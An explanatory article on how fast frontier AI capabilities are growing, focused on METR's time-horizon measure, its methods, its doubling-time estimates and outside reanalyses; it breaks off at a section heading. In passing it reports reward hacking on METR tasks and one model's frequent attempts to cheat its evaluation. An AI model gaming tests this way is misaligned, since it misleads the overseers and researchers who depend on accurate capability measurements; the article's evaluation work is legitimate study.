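# The pace of capability gains in frontier AI models

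## What is measured and what "non-linear" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from summarising a text to writing software, whereas most earlier systems did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop several of the best-known frontier models. People disagree about how fast these models have improved and whether the pace is steady, rising or falling, though few dispute that they have improved.

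Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections to reduce its mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Post-training then refines the result. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, scores the model's attempts at a task and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. It suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as a calculation with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Developers have used it to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly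 from post-training and from extra computation at the moment of use, and less from size alone. This shift in method may also have changed the pace of gains.

An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. This lets the model work through tasks that take many steps.

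Researchers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions, most often scored by the share a model gets right. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the usual pattern in an interview with Daniel Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Models do very poorly at first, and developers improve them until scores reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by errors in the answer key. The benchmark is then saturated and no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Scores can also mislead before saturation because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

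One benchmark therefore covers only a short stretch of history. Two measures are meant to cover more. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks. Across much the same models and years, the time horizon has grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen almost linearly, a pattern reported in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that set out the index's method.

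### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, as in 10, 12, 14, 16. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. A quantity with starting value x₀ and doubling time d reaches x₀ · 2^(t/d) after time t, and d stays constant however large the quantity becomes. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by equal factors.

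Superexponential growth bends upwards even on that graph, because the doubling time gets shorter. A task length of one hour that doubles first in twelve months, then in six, then in three reaches eight hours after 21 months, while a constant twelve-month doubling time would take 36. If every further doubling also took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 24 months, and the task length would grow without limit as that date approached. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Under milder kinds of superexponential growth, the task length stays finite at every date.

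"Non-linear" covers all of this, and slowing down as well. People also use it for a break in an otherwise straight line. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and then a new training method arrives. The method might add 5 points once, after which the old pace resumes, or it might raise the pace to 15 points a year for good. After one year, the gain is 15 points in both cases. After three years, it is 35 points with the one-off jump and 45 with the faster pace. Anyone who measures too soon after a break can't tell which kind it was, and the difference matters a great deal for a forecast.

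Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight shapes to each of its measures: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models (which allows for both a jump and a new slope), a line with a slowly growing extra term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before fitting, so a "linear" fit there means that the horizon grows exponentially, and an "exponential" fit means that its logarithm grows exponentially.

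### How the scale can decide the answer

Suppose that a model's successors take the same test once a year and score 50%, 75%, 90% and 96.4%.

| Year | Score | Points gained | Odds of a right answer | Log-odds | Errors per 100 | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1 | 0 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 3 | 1.1 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 15 | 9 | 2.2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 27 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

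All of these columns are calculated from the same four scores. Measured in points gained, progress is slowing sharply. The odds of a right answer, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, triple every year, which is exponential growth. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same 1.1 each year, which is linear growth. The factor by which each new model cuts the previous model's errors is increasing, so by that measure progress is speeding up.

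Part of the slowdown in points is an artefact, since no score can pass 100%. But odds are not always a better measure, because the value of a gain depends on the use. For an autopilot, scores of 75% and 90% may be equally worthless, and almost all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. For a system that attempts unsolved scientific problems, going from 0% to 5% could matter more than all later gains.

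Jumps and abrupt changes in slope remain visible when one smooth, steadily rising scale replaces another. The change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same number, so a slope that abruptly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. However, a suitable choice of scale can straighten or reverse a gradual bend. Evidence of a sudden break is therefore more informative than evidence of a curve, provided that the test itself has no break at that level, as it might if its makers joined an easy set of tasks to a hard one. In practice there are few data points, and Rein, in his conversation with Filan, called it "pretty sketchy" to fit bent lines to 10 or 15 of them.

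### Lewis's argument that capability has no scale

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), turned this difficulty into a general objection, which rests on the distinction between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as A being better than B. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts, so a rise from 20 to 30 is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Two kelvin is twice as hot as one kelvin, which is not true of degrees Celsius.

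Asking whether AI is accelerating, or whether one release was a bigger advance than another, requires an interval scale. Saying that a model is ten times better, or that capability grows exponentially, requires a ratio scale. Lewis claims that AI capability has neither, so it mostly makes sense to call one model better than another, but the question of how much better has no defined answer.

His reason is that two steps separate a score from the ability people care about. The first goes from the score to whatever the test measures, and the second from there to the ability itself. A ranking can be right even if both steps are inexact. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But nobody would call the first 50% better, because the size of a gap carries over only if both relationships are nearly as exact as a law of nature. Sometimes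 they are, as in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. Football is more typical. Running speed has a good unit and helps a player, but footballing ability is not proportional to it.

Comparing the pupils' odds doesn't solve the problem. Their odds of a right answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first has 9/4 times the odds of the second. That is a true ratio of success at answering questions like these, but how it translates into mathematical ability remains as unclear as before. Lewis makes the same complaint about the ECI. The index converts scores into points using an assumed S-shaped curve, much like the log-odds in the table, and that curve determines which gaps count as equal.

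Lewis concedes some limits to this argument. People can often put gaps in a rough order even where they can't measure them. The United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, though democracy has no unit. Similarly, people can tell a very large advance in AI from a very small one. The lack of a scale may not be permanent, either. Temperature had no agreed scale until physicists had spent a long time improving thermometers and theory together. Lewis thinks the measurement of AI could develop in the same way but is further from an agreed scale, because existing measures imply different forms of growth and there are few fixed points, like freezing and boiling, to calibrate against.

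### Human time and money as units

The main reply is that some units mean something outside the test, as Lizka Vaintrob argued in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), some months before Lewis wrote. Like Lewis, she distrusts ordinary benchmark scores, which she thinks can rank models loosely and mark milestones but can't support claims about speed. She is less wary of direct estimates of real quantities: the length of task a model can do, how much faster people work with its help, and the profit an agent earns. METR had claimed this advantage for human working time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), writing that it "permits a meaningful interpretation of absolute performance".

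Time has a true zero, so one task can take 5,400 times as long as another, but that does not make it 5,400 times as hard. The newsletter Understanding AI put GPT-2 (2019) at tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 (2025) at tasks of around three hours, and concluded that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". Filan pointed out to Rein that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for people who know how, yet most people would call the equation harder. Rein answered that METR leaves expertise out on purpose, because other benchmarks already cover problems that few people can solve, and models do well on those. Working time is meant to get closer to the ability to carry a long job through, which is reasonable to measure but is only one ability among several.

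Lewis's example is Anthropic's Claude, whose time horizon rose from 293 minutes in Opus 4.5 to 719 in Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress since the beginning of computing. The same is true of any quantity that keeps doubling, since the latest doubling always adds as much as all earlier growth. Lewis finds this conclusion absurd for "capability", but he allows that it is much less absurd for the amount of paid work a model could take on, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Even then, a model that completes eight-hour test tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work in an office.

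He rates money highest among the measures he considers. The price customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. Prices and revenues, however, lag behind the technology and respond to competition, subsidy and habit. They also extrapolate badly. One reader of Lewis's post remarked that Anthropic's revenue, if it stayed on its trend, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. And the price of human labour is a poor guide to how hard a task is for machines. As Rein pointed out to Filan, someone in the 1940s who judged by the cost of paying people to multiply ten-digit numbers would have expected the task to be extremely hard for machines, but computers were soon doing it very well.

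So the reply works only for the quantity that the unit measures. Testing the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" requires a unit, such as the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. Data can then confirm or refute that this length doubles every so many months, whatever one thinks of capability in general.

### What to ask of each study

The shape of a study's graph therefore matters less than the study's details, such as whether the researchers scored a percentage, an index, hours or money. A levelling-off in percentages near 100 means something quite different from a levelling-off in hours.

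METR compares the models with people who have relevant expertise because, as Rein put it, timing someone picked off the street would reveal little about how the work gets done. Lewis notes that a two-hour task could become a one-hour task if the people timed were more able, or a four-hour task if they were less able.

The measured pace of progress depends on which tasks are tested. Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems, on which a jump of 20 percentage points is 60 problems. The jump might reflect a real acceleration in mathematical skill or one new trick that solved 60 similar problems, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks that a computer can mark, so a benchmark made of such tasks may show faster progress than other work would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes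 an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

A trend also depends on the dates it covers. Release schedules alone can distort it, since a company may hold a model back for six months or release it in many small instalments, but the starting year matters more. When METR fitted its trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, instead of going back to 2019, its estimated date for AI completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate was about two and a half years earlier.

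## Tasks timed against human experts

To estimate time horizons, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives AI agents the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and applied it to models from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's o3 (2025). They first published the study in March 2025 and added o3 in a later revision.

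### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from a collection called HCAST, and they take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The other 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds. The researchers wrote these so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

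One short task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the operating system) from four file names: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. People need about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a Python program that converts data files from one format to another. The person or agent has to infer the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that simulates financial trades. The solution needs custom code for graphics processors, must keep every function of the original, and should run 30 times as fast.

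Kwa and colleagues judged that the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package, can take ten minutes. Tasks that could stand alone as small paid projects start at around one hour.

METR also wants each task to be a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. Its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

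A computer scores every task, which makes thousands of attempts affordable to mark but limits the suite to verifiable tasks.

### Timing the people

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

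Many of those attempts failed. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%), compared with 236 of 249 (95%) on the very short tasks. METR rates a task's length by the successful attempts only, so when most people fail a task, its length is based on the few who finished. An agent that completes half of the longer tasks is not obviously behind the people who attempted them, since they also failed about half the time.

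METR combines the times from successful attempts using the geometric mean, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, which is twice the first and half the second. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves. These tasks were a small part of the original suite, but estimates became far more common as METR added longer tasks.

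### Running the agents and fitting the curve

To test a model, METR's staff connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its loop of actions. They adjust this set-up on a small group of development tasks, then run the agent on each task in the main suite six times, down from about eight in the 2025 study. They also look for reward hacking, where the agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore those runs where necessary. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

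Every run then counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. To reduce the influence of groups of similar tasks, the researchers also weight each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so a group of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

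Next comes a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an agent with a 50% time horizon h, attempting a task that takes people time t, it can be written in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. The exponent β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent, as the values that best match its successes and failures. The method resembles the statistics behind school examinations, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, while examiners infer a question's difficulty from how many candidates get it right.

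The formula assumes that every doubling of task length divides an agent's odds of success by the same factor. Later re-analyses, such as Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), have relaxed this assumption. Kwa and colleagues found the fit fairly good. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success, though success jumped at around one minute, where the very short tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

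### A worked example with GPT-5

METR's first estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the previous records as 1 hour 50 minutes at 50%, held by xAI's Grok 4, and 20 minutes at 80%, shared by o3 and Claude 4 Opus. Both records rose by about a quarter.

These two points determine the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so (137 / 25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81. For a four-hour (240-minute) task, the odds are (137 / 240)^0.81, or about 0.63, so the predicted success rate is 0.63 / 1.63, or 39%. The other rows below come from the same calculation.

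| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp limit at two hours. Each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.76, so it should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks but fail one in five 25-minute tasks. Extending this curve to 99% success gives a task length of only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

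An agent with an average success rate of 50% might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. GPT-5 was between these extremes on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours. METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder, the only group where trying again would help.

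After changing its task suite in January 2026, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model itself had not changed. If the slope of the curve relating success to task length stayed the same, predicted success on a four-hour task would rise from 39% to 48%. The new estimate was still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under two hours to eight hours.

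### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go, while a person would build it in stages, and they look up less. METR does not report exact running times, which depend heavily on the company hosting the model and on the set-up.

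A two-hour horizon is based on the times of people who come to each task new, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An experienced employee who knew the project would usually be quicker. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a maintainer would finish a two-hour task in 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates on these changes matched what was expected from their horizons when task length was measured by the contractors' times, but were lower than expected when it was measured by the maintainers' times.

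The ratio matters to employers because their existing staff already have this knowledge. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may save a newcomer a day but an experienced employee about an hour. METR also limits its claims to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, since horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

### The seven-month trend

The researchers plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

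Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happened to contain easy ones would lengthen every model's measured horizon, raising the line but hardly changing its slope. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given actual horizon just under two years later than the line indicates, but the doubling time would still be seven months.

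The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. In the formula, h grew while β stayed roughly constant. Newer models could do longer tasks, but their success rate declined just as gradually around the new horizon.

The researchers also read the records of failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of these runs, and o1 did so in 2. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1 was failing at harder tasks. Both models struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information nobody had pointed them to.

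For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might have been faster than before.

### A new suite and a shorter doubling time

By the end of 2025 the best models were completing most of METR's longest tasks, and METR needed more long tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take.

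METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The doubling time depended on both the suite and the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Yearly growth, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For models from before 2023, both columns use the old estimates, because METR did not retest them.)

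In both suites, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is measured from a later starting year, as would be expected if progress were accelerating. The size of the acceleration depends on the suite. For models since 2023, the change of tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, although the old and new suites shared most of their tasks and covered mostly the same models.

The doubling time got shorter because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Two early versions of GPT-4 dropped, one from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the other from 5.4 to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose by 55% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR had also switched testing software, which made only a small difference. It thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. No single doubling time is correct,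 because there is no obviously correct mix of software tasks.

Individual horizons are even less settled. Published figures for o3 include 92, 110 and 121 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one, and Lewis used a later figure of 293. Some of these changes came from the statistical method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

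### Running out of long tasks

The choice of statistical model mattered more and more because the suite was saturating. To find an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the data show only that its horizon is near or beyond the length of those tasks. The estimate then depends on a few failures, the assumed shape of the curve and guesses about how long the tasks take people.

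Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, shows how wide the uncertainty became. Its 50% horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above Opus 4.5's estimate of about five hours, and the high end is more than a working week. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, though she works at METR and rates its benchmarks among the best available. She still thought the release showed that her forecasts for the year were much too conservative.

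In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published time horizon at that point. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat.

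METR could no longer measure the strongest models with the tasks it had, so the gap in the chart during these months is not evidence for or against a slowdown in progress.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR introduced a harder suite, with tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old one and some that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time was 3.6 months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.9). Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, but they did less well on costlier tasks.

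A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. The ends of the interval correspond to growth of about five and fifty times a year, so the pace is still very uncertain, but even the slow end is faster than the old seven-month trend.

The update is good evidence that the faster pace of recent years continued, but it is less clear whether growth sped up further during 2026. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Both earlier estimates lie inside the new interval.

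We also can't measure the pace by comparing the 27 hours with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because the two numbers come from different tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR's staff consistently overestimated how long the longest tasks take people, the newest models' horizons would be too long and the trend too steep.

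Faisal's headline comes from a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is compatible with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, because a model can complete some tasks well beyond that horizon. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does, such a model would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks and would reach 80% success only on tasks of around five hours.

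### Tests of judgment

A computer can mark all the tasks described so far. But METR wants to know how close AI is to automating AI research, much of which has no answer key. A researcher choosing what to study next, for example, may not find out for months whether the choice was good. The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

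Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Apparently, an evaluation can narrowly pass the bar and still not be one METR would use.

Comparing this progress with the 3.6-month doubling can't show whether judgment is improving more slowly, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ratings on an ordinal scale and have no doubling time. There are also few such tasks, and checkable tasks can't substitute for them because training may improve the two kinds of work at different rates. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

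The same difficulty affects assessments of individual models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. METR based that judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

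## Checks on the time-horizon trend

METR publishes its results run by run, and both its own staff and outsiders have reanalysed them. They have checked both individual models' horizons and the growth rate. An error that affects every task by the same proportion changes the horizons but not the doubling time. The growth rate is wrong only if the error is larger for some models than for others, for instance because METR overestimates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones.

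### How wrong a single horizon can be

The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was in the curve fitting, not the data. The program fitted a curve to each model's results but also penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the long end, where there are few data, and a flatter curve moves that point to longer tasks. The correction therefore shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to make weak models' horizons too short.

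Alexander Barry, who described the mistake for METR, also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, and found that its 12-hour horizon depended partly on tasks that take a few minutes or less. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so even an occasional failure there flattens the whole curve. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved.

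| Analysis by Barry | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min |

Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

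The correction for human times addresses errors in the measured and estimated lengths of tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the staff's estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of models near the top of the suite. To gauge the effect, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is very rough. Doubling the error sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

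Most of Barry's alternatives shorten recent horizons, but other choices lengthen them. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included people's failed attempts at tasks, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. Failed attempts are informative because someone who gives up after three hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Thomas Kwa defended the omission in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He also listed smaller judgment calls, such as using the geometric mean. An ordinary average would have made the human times about 25% longer.

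Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the record. GPT-5 beat the previous record by about 25%, which by that standard was too small a gain to mean much by itself.

The 80% horizons are even less reliable, because METR takes them from the same two-parameter curve instead of fitting them separately. Analysts don't yet agree on whether they are too short or too long. Barry's alternatives mostly make them longer, by up to a factor of two, but Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that they are about ten times too long.

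### What a tenfold gain means

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They inferred each task's difficulty from METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, while fitting a flexible curve that relates human time to difficulty.

Over most of the range, a task's difficulty for models rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. On average, 25-minute tasks are only slightly harder for a model than 3-minute ones, so a model that can do the 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do the 25-minute ones.

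Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's graph. A tenfold gain always means tasks that take people ten times as long, but the improvement needed to produce it depends on the starting horizon.

The effect is largest for models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' re-estimated horizons fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

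Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of each model's general ability on these tasks, without converting those estimates into minutes. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a closer match than between METR's horizons and the re-estimated horizons. METR's straight line may therefore reflect a steady rise in ability at this kind of task, with minutes as an approximate label. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and neither method of estimating horizons uses release dates.

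The longest tasks in this suite take about 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond that. If it flattens again, time horizons could grow quickly with little improvement in the models, and if it rises more steeply, they could stall while the models keep improving.

### Whether the growth rate holds

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and doubling times, including the uncertainty from having only one or two successful attempts at a task, or none. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

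The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in task times because the trend covers such a wide range. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If METR's times for the longest tasks are double what they should be and its times for the shortest are right, the horizon actually doubled about 12 times, and the doubling time is about 8% longer than estimated.

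The same error affects the doubling time more over a shorter period. On the January 2026 suite, METR estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The horizon then doubled six times in the year and a half to Opus 4.5. If the times for the long tasks were double their true values, the horizon doubled only five times, and the doubling time is 20% longer. The recent, faster pace is therefore less certain than the long-run trend. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because staff had estimated the lengths of most of the long tasks.

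ErnestScribbler could not test one bias without more data from METR. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, they would have finished them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and METR would have understated the length of the hard tasks. Real growth would then be faster than the published trend.

Changing the shape of the success curve makes little difference to the estimated pace. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refitted the data for 18 frontier models, using a method that assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer, and again found that time horizons double roughly every four months.

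The doubling time, however, depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, who also fail more often on longer tasks. By this measure, the doubling time was 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new horizon is the point where the falling success rates of the model and the participants cross. If the two curves cross at a shallow angle, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way. The measure also relies on human failure rates, which Kwa considers a poor guide to difficulty. The 1.9-month figure is best read as showing how quickly models are overtaking those participants in reliability.

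A stable average growth rate does not show whether growth is speeding up. Moss fitted four different growth curves to METR's data. All four fit equally well, but their forecasts diverged widely.

These studies reuse METR's tasks, human times and runs, so their agreement doesn't amount to replication. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that even METR's two public data releases have 155 tasks in common, out of 170 in the first and 228 in the second. Reanalysis can rule out a mistake in the statistics, but it can't show whether different tasks or different people would have given the same trend.

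### The critics' case

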